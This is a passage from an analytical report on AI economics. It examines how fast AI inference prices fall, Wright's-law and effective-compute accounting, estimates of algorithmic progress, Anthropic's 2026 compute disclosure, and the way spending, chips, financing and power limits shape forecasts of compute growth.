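By this measure, AI gets cheaper by about as much in a quarter as DNA sequencing did in a year. The comparison somewhat overstates AI's advantage, because the main AI data cover only about three years, starting in 2023, while the series for batteries, computing and electricity cover decades and include slow periods. TechSpot notes that the AI figures before 2023 are partly extrapolated and that the computing data end in 2001. Also, unlike a battery's price per unit of storage, the AI price is tracked from when a capability first became possible, and it falls fastest in the first months after that.

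### Why another study found a slower fall

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, studied prices from April 2024 to November 2025. They calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest token prices on offer. They then used a regression to estimate how the logarithm of this cost changed over time among models with the same score. Their main results cover only models on the price-performance frontier, which are those for which no earlier model was both cheaper and better.

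On GPQA Diamond, the cost fell 5.3-fold a year (90 percent interval 2.4 to 11.5). It fell 11.7-fold (5.3 to 25.9) on practice papers for the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and 4.7-fold (0.7 to 32) on SWE-bench Verified. The SWE-bench Verified estimate comes from only 13 data points, and its interval includes the possibility that the cost rose.

Part of the gap between the two studies comes from the choice of subjects. Both found the fastest decline in mathematics, and Epoch AI's 13-fold average is within Gundlach and colleagues' interval for the AIME. Epoch AI's data also start earlier and run into 2026, when GPT-5.6 Luna and other cheap models appeared.

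The methods also select different models. Gundlach and colleagues fitted one average rate across models with high and low scores, whereas Epoch AI looked for the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu describes Epoch AI's search as covering different models, reasoning settings and token budgets, which gives it more chances to find a low price. When Gundlach and colleagues divided the GPQA results into bands, the price fell 31-fold a year in the highest band and only 1.7-fold in the lowest. An average over many scores therefore depends heavily on how many of them are new and difficult.

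Both studies count the tokens a model uses, which matters because reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Epoch AI had earlier measured only the price per token and found declines of 9- to 900-fold a year. Zhu found that the price per token fell by only 40 percent, but this figure covers the whole range of models on sale, including many that are not good value. Zhu could not establish any decline in the price per completed task, but the data included only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier, too few to test Epoch AI's result.

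Gundlach and colleagues also tried to isolate technical progress by looking at open-weight models, whose parameters are free to download. Any company can run these models, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. Their cost fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on the AIME papers. The researchers then removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which they estimated at 30 percent a year, and attributed the remaining annual fall of about 3.2- to 3.3-fold to algorithms.

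That remainder includes more than the effects of research. The researchers define algorithmic progress broadly, as any reduction in the computation needed for a task, including reductions from better training data. If engineers learned from serving billions of tokens how to serve them with less computation, the remainder would include that saving too.

### A Wright's-law calculation for tokens

Sahal's identity, w = m/g, makes it easy to turn these prices into an experience curve. A 13-fold yearly fall in price gives m = ln(13), or 2.56. Suppose that cumulative tokens grow tenfold a year, so that g = ln(10), or 2.30. Then

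w = 2.56 / 2.30 = 1.11

and 2^(−1.11) is 0.46, so each doubling of cumulative tokens cuts the price by about 54 percent. If tokens grow only fivefold, the exponent is 1.59 and each doubling cuts the price by about 67 percent.

Both growth rates for tokens are assumptions for illustration, not measurements. The table applies them to all the price estimates. It uses Gundlach and colleagues' GPQA figure and rounds their remainder for algorithms to threefold:

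| Price estimate | Yearly fall | Fall per doubling if tokens grow tenfold | Fall per doubling if tokens grow fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roodman and Bye | 13-fold | 54% | 67% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, science exam | 5.3-fold | 40% | 51% |
| Gundlach and colleagues, algorithms only | 3-fold | 28% | 38% |
| Zhu, per token | 1.7-fold | 14% | 20% |

The results range from less than Wright found for aircraft to far more. By choosing the price series and growth rate, a forecaster could make AI look like an ordinary industry or unlike anything before it. Even the 54 percent figure is not far from the roughly 45 percent that Lafond and colleagues' exponent implies for transistors. If token production really grows this fast, that growth could account for much of the difference between AI's yearly price declines and those of older technologies.

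The assumption about what makes prices fall matters a great deal once growth slows. If cumulative tokens doubled each year instead of growing tenfold, the price would fall by 54 percent a year under Wright's law with an exponent of 1.11, but still by 92 percent a year under a Moore-style law.

### Why the fit does not show that production lowers the price

The calculation would give an equally neat exponent even if tokens had no effect on prices. Research spending, the number of AI engineers and data centres' electricity use have also grown, and any of them that grew at a steady rate would fit the formula as well as tokens do.

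Cheaper tokens may also cause more production, because customers ask more questions and find uses that were too expensive before. The study of American production in the Second World War could partly separate this effect from the effect of production on cost because military needs drove demand. AI usage has no comparable source of growth that is clearly unrelated to its price and quality.

If a company learned mainly from its own production, newcomers should have higher costs than established rivals. Yet DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, entered the market in 2024 with a model priced at $0.14 per million tokens, while OpenAI's GPT-4o cost $5. In early 2025, when it had served far fewer customers than OpenAI, DeepSeek offered its R1 model at $0.55, 96 percent less than OpenAI charged for o1.

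Du points to a design that uses only part of the model for each token. DeepSeek's model, for example, uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, which cuts the computation per token about 18-fold. An engineer can copy this design without having served any tokens. The example is evidence against learning that stays inside one company, but firms could still learn as an industry if they publish their methods and hire each other's staff.

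### Subsidies and profit margins

Wright's law is about costs, but all these studies use prices. Nils Lehr, an economist commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, objected that investors have let AI companies run at a loss, so prices may have fallen partly because companies subsidise their users.

A subsidy could explain the trend only if it kept growing, because a price that is always half the cost falls as fast as the cost. If a company first charged exactly what an answer cost it, and its costs then fell fivefold a year while its prices fell 13-fold, it would be charging about 15 percent of its costs after two years and about 2 percent after four. Subsidies could therefore distort the rate for a year or two but could hardly account for most of a long decline.

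Profit margins have a similar limit for a single product, since a company can cut a high margin to zero only once. But each new level of capability may bring a new high margin, which competitors then remove. Prices could then fall quickly after every advance, as Epoch AI found, even if costs fell more slowly. In Gundlach and colleagues' results, the overall decline was about 2.5 times as large as the decline for open-weight models on the AIME papers, but only about 1.2 times as large on GPQA Diamond.

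Du argues that competition became the main influence on prices in May 2024, when a statistical test finds a break in the trend. The evidence for that date is rather weak, because it comes from about 60 prices that Du compiled by hand, and because Du chose the date with the strongest result without adjusting the significance level for the search. DeepSeek-R1's low price is better evidence that o1's price included a large margin, provided that DeepSeek was not selling at a loss.

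### Old capabilities and new ones

A falling price for last year's performance is weak evidence about the cost of doing something new. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching older models fell. About half of the progress on GPQA Diamond was associated with higher spending on each run. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run o3 on ARC-AGI.

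The two trends are compatible because developers make an existing ability cheaper, then use larger models and longer reasoning to reach the next one. Epoch AI argues that reinforcement learning makes new tasks possible largely by helping models use longer outputs well, and harder tasks often need more steps anyway.

A price curve can therefore help an accounting firm estimate when a model that is already good enough for its work will become cheap enough. If no model can yet do the work at any price, the curve has no starting point. Even when a model is good enough, the benchmark price leaves out the cost of failed attempts and of people to check the results, and these costs may fall much more slowly.

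### The case for an experience curve

It is still reasonable to think that the cost per token follows a real experience curve. Serving tokens is a continuous industrial process with expensive equipment and a large volume of output. Small savings are worth a lot at that volume, and engineers can see immediately whether a change achieves them. Serving tokens is therefore much more like production in Wright's aircraft factory than training a single model is.

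Savings that arrive with new models could also come from learning by doing, because an industry can use what it learned from one design in the next. Zhu cites research that found a similar pattern in microprocessors. The posted prices of existing chips became slow to change, so an index that followed them missed much of the improvement that came with new chips. Transistors still fit Wright's law well. DeepSeek's low prices are consistent with learning from earlier designs if the lessons spread between companies.

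On this view, the number of tokens served is useful for forecasting the cost of running AI, but forecasting what AI can do requires another measure, such as training compute. The hardest part is separating what engineers learn by serving customers from what they learn through research in the same years. A company could start by using its own records to track the cost per token of one unchanged model on the same chips. If that cost kept falling as the model served more tokens, even after adjusting for larger batches, that would be much better evidence of learning by doing than any list of public prices.

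## Can hardware, spending and algorithms be told apart?

A language model trained in 2026 outperforms one from 2023 because its developer spent more money, each dollar bought more computation, and better methods got more out of that computation. These causes need not continue at the same pace, since a company can run short of money while its researchers still have good ideas. Forecasters have therefore tried to measure each cause separately, and the contribution of better methods has been by far the hardest to estimate.

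### The standard accounting

Training compute, F, is the money spent on a training run, S, multiplied by price-performance, P. Effective compute, E, also includes algorithmic efficiency, A, measured relative to a base year:

E = F × A = S × P × A

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains effective compute as the amount of compute a developer would have needed to reach the same capability with older methods. If new methods need only a third as many operations, a training run of 10^25 operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10^25 operations.

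Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the growth rates add:

growth of ln E = growth of ln S + growth of ln P + growth of ln A

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. If price-performance improves 1.3-fold a year and algorithmic efficiency 3-fold, then spending must grow about 3.2-fold a year and effective compute about 12-fold. The natural logarithms of the three growth rates are 1.15 for spending, 0.26 for price-performance and 1.10 for algorithmic efficiency, so spending accounts for 46 percent of the growth in effective compute, cheaper hardware for 10 percent and better algorithms for 44 percent.

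An analyst with access to a company's accounts could separate spending from price-performance fairly well, because companies record what they pay for chips. But this accounting would sometimes count a better algorithm as cheaper hardware. FlashAttention, for example, is an algorithm that carries out one step of the calculation in less time and with less energy, without changing the number of operations.

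Nobody keeps a record of algorithmic efficiency, so researchers infer it from whatever improvement in capability the growth of compute does not explain. Millidge, in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, objects to calling this remainder "algorithmic progress" because much of it comes from better training text. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, examined changes in models and data separately. They compared GPT-2 with OLMo-2, a much newer open model, and compared a 2019 collection of about 9 billion tokens, taken from web pages that Reddit users had recommended, with a far larger one that a trained program had filtered for useful text. Data contributed more, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on the models mattered little.

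### Why the data give only one slope

Suppose that a model's capability score, C, depends on the logarithm of its training compute and on its date, t:

C = k · ln F + a · t + constant

Here k is the gain from multiplying compute by e (about 2.7), and a is the yearly gain from better methods when compute stays the same. If compute itself grows exponentially at a rate g, then ln F equals g · t plus a constant, and the formula becomes

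C = (k · g + a) · t + constant

A chart of capability over time shows only the combined slope, k · g + a. A larger k with a correspondingly smaller a gives exactly the same line. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and fitting the line more carefully can't solve it.

The choice of k matters a great deal for estimates of algorithmic progress. Dividing a by k converts better methods into an equivalent amount of compute, so one year of them is worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(a/k). On the original scale that Ho and colleagues used, before Epoch AI rescaled it into the ECI, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65. The best models improved by 0.55 a year. If compute grew 4.1-fold a year, g is 1.41, and each of these values of k reproduces the observed slope:

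| Value of k | Share of improvement due to compute | Implied yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 31% | 24-fold |
| 0.168 | 43% | 6.4-fold |
| 0.20 | 51% | 3.8-fold |
| 0.39 | 100% | none |

The same record of progress is therefore compatible with a 24-fold yearly gain in efficiency and with no gain at all. Adding more models on the same trend wouldn't help determine which is correct.

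A sudden improvement is just as hard to explain. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* lists several possible causes for the jump in Anthropic's scores in 2026. Anthropic might have done an unusually large training run, as the roughly fivefold higher cost of its Mythos model suggests. In that case, it brought forward some future progress and could not keep up the pace. It might also have been catching up after falling behind, or its researchers might have become more productive with help from AI. These explanations all fit the jump, but they have very different implications for the following year.

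Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in methods. Ho and colleagues used three generations of Llama, Meta's downloadable models. Meta trained several sizes in each generation with the same algorithms and data, so differences in score within a generation should come from compute. The three generations gave k values of 0.18, 0.20 and 0.12, averaging 0.168. Ho and colleagues combined these values with the scores of the best models to estimate that the compute needed for a given capability fell about 6-fold a year.

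The estimate uses only twelve models from one company and ranges from no improvement to a 50-fold improvement a year. Much of the spread comes from Llama 3.1, the generation with the lowest k, which on its own implies a 20-fold gain. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that figure but had no strong reason to leave it out.

### Estimates from 3-fold to 60-fold

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) analysed hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months. That is a gain of about 3-fold a year, the figure forecasters used most before 2025. The study covered only pretraining, so the 2025 estimate, which is based on benchmark scores, is unsurprisingly higher.

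The 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Researcher Parker Whitfill pointed out that this could bias the result, because the companies with the most compute may also have the best methods, and a regression can then attribute the effect of one to the other. In an Epoch AI article, one of the study's researchers calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" and accepts that the true growth rate could be as much as nine times slower.

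The highest of the prominent estimates comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which measures a different quantity, how quickly other developers can match a capability that some model has already reached. MIRI, a research institute concerned with the risks of advanced AI, used models from 2023 to 2025. For each of a series of scores on an index combining ten benchmarks, the study identified the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line and 57-fold on a weighted average, which is rounded up to 60 in the title.

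Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B came out about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored higher with roughly a tenth of the training compute. That is equivalent to a reduction in training compute of about 40-fold a year.

In the comments on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a reader objected that the result depended on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Their developers had apparently used enormous amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so later models could easily look efficient by comparison. The author repeated the analysis without them and got 44-fold a year for the weighted average and 16-fold for the median. The reader then withdrew the objection and agreed that 3-fold was too low for catch-up, but still thought the new figures were too high.

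The weighted average is also fragile because it depends heavily on one band of scores. That band covers models released between February and September 2025 and had an implied rate of about 30,000-fold a year. Leaving it out, with the study's own weights, reduces the average from 57-fold to about 25-fold. The median is less sensitive to an outlier like this, but it too may overstate progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the tests, and because reasoning models use extra compute when they answer, which the study does not count. The study's author estimates 20-fold overall, with an 80 percent interval from 2 to 200.

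Even a perfect measurement of catch-up would not give the A in the effective-compute formula. A developer can train a small model on the answers of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI's article describes an early case, DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of the compute. The 3 percent excludes the compute used to train the larger model. A company trying to build the most capable model has no stronger model to copy, so it can't expect the same reduction in compute.

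| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| The 2024 study | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models, by benchmark score | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| Epoch AI | One researcher's best guess for all training | 10-fold (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Matching a capability that already exists, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three published rates that correspond to halving times of six to eight months, but argues that they are largely unrelated. Two concern training efficiency, and the third concerns the cost of running a finished model.

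### Gains that grow with the size of the run

Anyone who quotes a single yearly rate assumes that better methods save the same fraction of compute in small and large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues tested this assumption by training small language models of several designs on the same web text.

The older design, the LSTM, reads a text one token at a time and was standard before 2017. The newer one, the Transformer, compares the tokens of a passage with each other directly and is the basis of today's language models. The researchers first removed individual improvements from a small modern Transformer and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the tested improvements together, including the switch from the LSTM, cut it 7.9-fold. Multiplying their separate effects would give 21.7-fold,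 so some of those effects evidently overlapped.

The researchers then trained both designs at many sizes. In each case, the loss fell along a curve of the form

L = 1.9 + B · F^(−α)

The 1.9 is the part of the loss that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. The exponent α was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so extra compute helped the Transformer more. Setting the two losses equal shows how much compute an LSTM would need to match a Transformer that uses F operations. The ratio between the two grows as

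F^(0.093/0.067 − 1) = F^0.39

Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute therefore multiplies its efficiency advantage by about 2.4. In the measurements, the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a loss that small runs could reach and 29 times as efficient at a lower loss.

At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which the researchers take as typical of notable models in 2023, the extrapolated advantage of all the improvements together is 3,360-fold. Two changes account for 88 percent of it in logarithmic terms. The larger is the switch to the Transformer, and the other is a change in how developers divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. In 2020, Kaplan and other researchers at OpenAI had recommended putting most of any extra compute into a bigger model. The "Chinchilla" study of 2022 found that developers should increase model size and training text about equally,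 and the benefit of doing so also grows with scale.

Algorithmic progress then has no single annual rate. Suppose a developer uses the same modern Transformer design every year and increases its training compute 4.1-fold annually. Measured against an LSTM, its efficiency rises by about 63 percent a year in Gundlach and colleagues' extrapolation, only because the runs get bigger. The researchers assume that the design includes a mixture of experts, which uses only part of the model for each token and doubles efficiency at any size. Measured against an ordinary Transformer, the developer's efficiency is therefore always twice as high and does not grow. A second developer with the same design and fixed training compute would see no growth by either measure. To give a rate, a researcher has to specify which older method is the reference and how large the training runs are.

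Algorithmic progress can help large developers far more than small ones. At about 10^16 operations, the researchers estimate that a decade of algorithmic progress brought perhaps a 20-fold gain, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to Moore's law over ten years. At the scale of the largest runs, the gain from algorithms was in the thousands.

The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI's article notes that the conclusions extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude of compute. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent either way, the total gain at 2023 scale ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. They did not test training data or reinforcement learning.

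The switch from the LSTM to the Transformer also can't explain the more recent estimates, because the models behind the 6-fold and 16- to 60-fold figures are almost all Transformers. Newer methods may also work better at large scales, but Ho and colleagues say they lack the data to test this. Epoch AI's article gives some evidence against this as the main explanation, since capabilities improved over the past year without much growth in training compute. Better data seems a more likely cause.

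### Better methods also cost money

The effective-compute formula lists efficiency separately from spending, which makes it look as if good ideas arrive for free. In practice, researchers need a great deal of compute to find out which ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model of this:

rate of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

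Doubling the compute for experiments while keeping the same researchers raises the rate of progress by 37 percent, and doubling both compute and researchers doubles it. These figures depend on assumed exponents, but progress clearly requires both inputs, since researchers need chips to test their ideas and a laboratory with no ideas to test has little use for them.

Scale-dependent methods make the search more expensive. Their advantage appears only in large runs, so in a cheap trial such a method may look no better than the existing one, or even worse, and researchers have to pay for a larger trial to recognise it. Better training data is also expensive, and OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it, according to Epoch AI's article.

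Growing budgets pay both for larger training runs and for some of the algorithmic progress that makes those runs more efficient. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that algorithms supply around 60 or 80 percent of AI progress. Even if that is right, 60 or 80 percent of the progress would not necessarily continue if companies stopped increasing their budgets.

### What Anthropic disclosed in December 2026

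Outsiders made most of the estimates of training compute for private models until Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in a post. He also wrote there that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Kaplan credits rapid algorithmic progress for this.

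Faisal notes that the figure was much lower than outsiders had assumed. It includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). In a reply there, the commentator Vladimir Nesov says he had guessed 3 × 10^26 operations for the Claude Opus 4 series. He also points out that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could have used more.

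If outsiders have overestimated the compute of recent private models, studies that rely on their figures would understate those models' efficiency and therefore algorithmic progress. The disclosure is also close to the kind of evidence needed to solve the identification problem. If a company's training compute stayed flat while its models kept improving, g would be near zero and almost all of the slope would have to come from better methods.

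Anthropic has not shown that this happened. It gave an upper limit on training compute for most of one year's models, and nobody can calculate a growth rate without comparable figures for earlier years. The limit also doesn't cover the compute the company used for research. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who announced the figure on the same day, called compute an important foundation of AI research. He also said that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. Kaplan's statement is good evidence that better methods matter a lot at one leading company, but it doesn't settle whether the right number is 3-fold or 20-fold.

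### Extrapolating the total

A forecaster may not need to separate the contributions of hardware, spending and algorithms. If compute and methods both keep improving at their old rates, the combined slope stays the same, and the forecast is correct whatever the true values of k and a. Farmer and Lafond forecast technology costs this way, and Ho and colleagues used the same approach for AI. Without needing their estimate of algorithmic progress, they extended the slope of 0.55 a year for three years, which gives a gain of 1.65 by October 2028, or about one and a half times the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

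The shortcut fails when one component changes its growth rate and the others don't make up for it. Ho and colleagues mention that compute growth could slow, or that algorithmic progress could speed up because AI systems help with the research.

Suppose companies stop increasing their spending on training runs, so that compute grows only 1.3-fold a year from cheaper hardware instead of 4.1-fold. Meanwhile, methods keep improving as before. The new slope is 0.55 minus k times the fall in g, which is 1.15. The three-year gain now depends on the value of k that the old trend could not reveal:

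| Value of k | Three-year gain if trends continue | Three-year gain if spending levels off |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1.65 | 1.24 |
| 0.168 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.20 | 1.65 | 0.96 |
| 0.39 | 1.65 | 0.31 |

Forecasters who disagreed completely about what caused past progress would have made the same prediction until spending levelled off. After that, one would expect progress to continue at three-quarters of its old pace, and another would expect less than a fifth.

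The first three rows are probably too optimistic about such a slowdown, because they leave out its effect on algorithmic progress. Smaller training runs would gain less from methods that work better at larger scale. A company under financial pressure might also cut the experiments that lead to new methods.

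## Is growth in AI computing power a law or a spending decision?

Computing power for AI can grow because each dollar buys better chips or because companies spend more. Chips have improved for decades through booms and recessions, whereas a company can cut its budget at any time. A forecast of AI compute is therefore less reliable the more it depends on growth in spending.

### Better chips and more money

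Epoch AI compared two Nvidia chips, the P100 of 2016 and the GB300, which began selling in 2025. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much but has roughly 200 times the performance, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing power. Spread over nine years, that is

37^(1/9) = 1.49

or 49 percent a year. Epoch AI also averaged the performance per dollar of the AI chips sold in each quarter from 2023 to 2025, and again found growth of 49 percent a year (90 percent interval 36 to 66). With an interval that wide, such an exact match is partly luck.

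Performance per dollar has improved unevenly. It rose by only 6 percent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Performance per dollar also depends on the seller's profit margin. Google's TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times the average performance per dollar of late 2025, partly because Google designs the chip itself and doesn't pay Nvidia's margin.

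These figures use the peak performance on a chip's specification sheet, adjusted for the precision of its arithmetic. Actual performance also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw compute grew 2.6-fold.

The largest training runs have grown much faster than chips have improved. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), their compute has increased fivefold a year since 2020 and their cost 3.5-fold. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, so the three estimates agree well. On a logarithmic scale, the share due to better chips is

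ln(1.49) / ln(5) = 0.40 / 1.61 = 25 percent

Chips account for 25 percent of the growth in AI computing power, and spending accounts for the other 75 percent. Given Epoch AI's interval for price-performance, the share due to chips could be anywhere from 19 to 32 percent.

The same calculation works for whole companies and for the industry. In the table, the OpenAI and Anthropic figures start from the companies' spending and assume that price-performance improves 1.49-fold a year. The other two rows start from compute.

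| What is growing | Compute, per year | Spending, per year | Share from better chips | Share from spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training runs | 5-fold | 3.4-fold | 25% | 75% |
| Anthropic's compute | 6-fold | 4-fold | 22% | 78% |
| OpenAI's compute | 4.5-fold | 3-fold | 27% | 73% |
| All new AI chips | 2.5-fold | 1.7-fold | 44% | 56% |

Better chips matter more for the industry as a whole, because total spending has grown more slowly than spending at the two leading companies. The 1.7-fold figure also agrees with the accounts of the hyperscalers, large cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts growth in their capital spending at a fairly steady 70 percent a year.

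The two company rows are rougher. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their chips, and hourly rental prices rose by about 30 percent in early 2026, so their money may have bought less computing power than the table suggests. The training row is also uncertain for recent years because Epoch AI has had little data on private models since early 2025.

Some of the spending on training has paid for longer runs instead of more chips. Epoch AI found that the length of frontier training runs grew 1.4-fold a year from 2020. That would account for about a fifth of a fivefold annual increase in training compute, measured on a logarithmic scale, though Epoch AI credits longer runs with a third of the growth since 2018. Developers can't extend their runs indefinitely, because a rival who starts later can use better chips and methods. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile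 and that developers will reach that limit around 2027. After that, they would need to add chips faster to keep training compute growing at the same rate.

### Spending in 2026

The companies were still increasing their budgets quickly in late 2026. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before.

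Industry-wide growth in AI computing power has slowed since the rush that followed ChatGPT. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some evidence of further slowing, but it is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, appears in the sales figures.

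### What could bend the curve

Revenue has so far given the companies a reason to keep spending. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $13 billion in August 2025 to more than $40 billion a year later. Anthropic's rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, then more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026. If revenue stopped growing, neither company could keep tripling its compute bill for long without much more money from investors or lenders.

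Borrowing lets companies build before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the project. Lenders committed $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips, which Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip designer Broadcom promised to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of that if Anthropic stops paying. Investors asked for 8.5 percent interest on the part Broadcom didn't back and 5.75 percent on most of the rest, though some of the gap is due to the order in which investors would be repaid.

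Epoch AI concludes that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. That seems right for 2026, but the loans depend on guarantees from suppliers that profit when AI companies expand. A fall in AI revenue could weaken the borrower and make its suppliers less willing to back the next loan. The hyperscalers also have less room than before to pay from their own income. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected the combined capital spending of five of them to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter.

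Electricity and construction impose delays that money can shorten only somewhat. Epoch AI estimates that running all the AI chips sold as of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build. In September 2025, Epoch AI estimated that a company can buy tens of thousands of chips in about half a year, but that a very large data centre or power plant takes two to three years and a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the wait. Investors prefer to see the returns on one project before they pay for a much larger one, so longer waits delay each later expansion. At the growth rate at the time, a company would have had a trillion dollars' worth of compute around 2030, but Epoch AI expected the delays to push that back to about 2035.

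The leading companies had not slowed down a year later. The 2025 analysis put the growth of OpenAI's computing power at 2.2-fold a year, based on its spending, and the more recent estimate is threefold. Companies can also build faster than usual, as xAI did when it completed its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. The argument about delays may still hold at the next tenfold increase, when companies need new factories as well as new buildings.

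Chip production depends on several specialised suppliers. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* identifies high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins memory and processor into one unit, as the bottlenecks of 2025. When these are scarce, a larger budget may raise prices instead of output. Strong demand gives sellers plenty of room to charge more. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes an estimate that the world's capacity to produce tokens grows three- to fourfold a year while demand for them grows about tenfold.

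OpenAI and Anthropic have outgrown these limits partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that together they used 15 to 20 percent of operational AI compute at the end of 2025. If they start from 20 percent and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples, they will have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. From then on, they could grow only about as fast as the industry.

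### How much would a slowdown delay AI?

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model to estimate what slower compute growth would do to METR's time horizon. They assume that the horizon, Y, depends on training compute, C, multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, A:

Y = F(A · C)

They also assume that better algorithms come from experiments, so progress depends on experimental compute, E:

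yearly growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If E grows at a steady rate, A settles into steady growth too. Its growth rate can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β rise in step, which requires

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Let γ be the percentage gain in the horizon from 1 percent more training compute. Then

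growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + (λ/β) × growth of E)

Suppose a company always divides its research compute between training and experiments in the same proportions. C and E then both grow at the rate of the total, g, and the formula becomes

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × g

From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months, and OpenAI's research compute also grew at a roughly constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues infer that the ratio between the two growth rates was constant over that period. If it stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute would also halve that of the horizon, which would then double every 14 months instead of every seven.

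They checked this by comparing models of different sizes within two downloadable families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, much as Ho and colleagues did with Llama. On logarithmic scales, the horizon rose with compute along roughly straight lines of similar slope. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, and the researchers don't consider evidence from only two families decisive.

The forecast uses OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. With that slowdown, an AI system with a 50 percent chance of completing a one-month task arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Easier milestones are delayed less because AI reaches them before the slowdown has had much effect. If the flattening in the Llama and Qwen results is real, the delays are longer. For example, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50 percent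 reliability grows from two years to seven.

The calendar dates are based on the seven-month doubling time, so any faster growth since 2025 would bring them forward. The more important assumption is that only compute produces better algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tried adding human researchers to the model, whose number at OpenAI has grown 1.6-fold a year. If hiring continued as before, halving compute growth would slow the horizon's growth by about 45 percent instead of 50.

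If algorithms kept improving at the old rate whatever happened to compute, the effect of a slowdown could be about half as large as the main model predicts, though still considerable. Whitfill and colleagues use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the old growth of the horizon proportional to 1 + 0.95. Halving only the growth of training compute lowers this to 0.5 + 0.95, a reduction of 26 percent. The model also excludes the possibility that AI systems speed up research without extra compute.

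### Moore's law needed rising investment too

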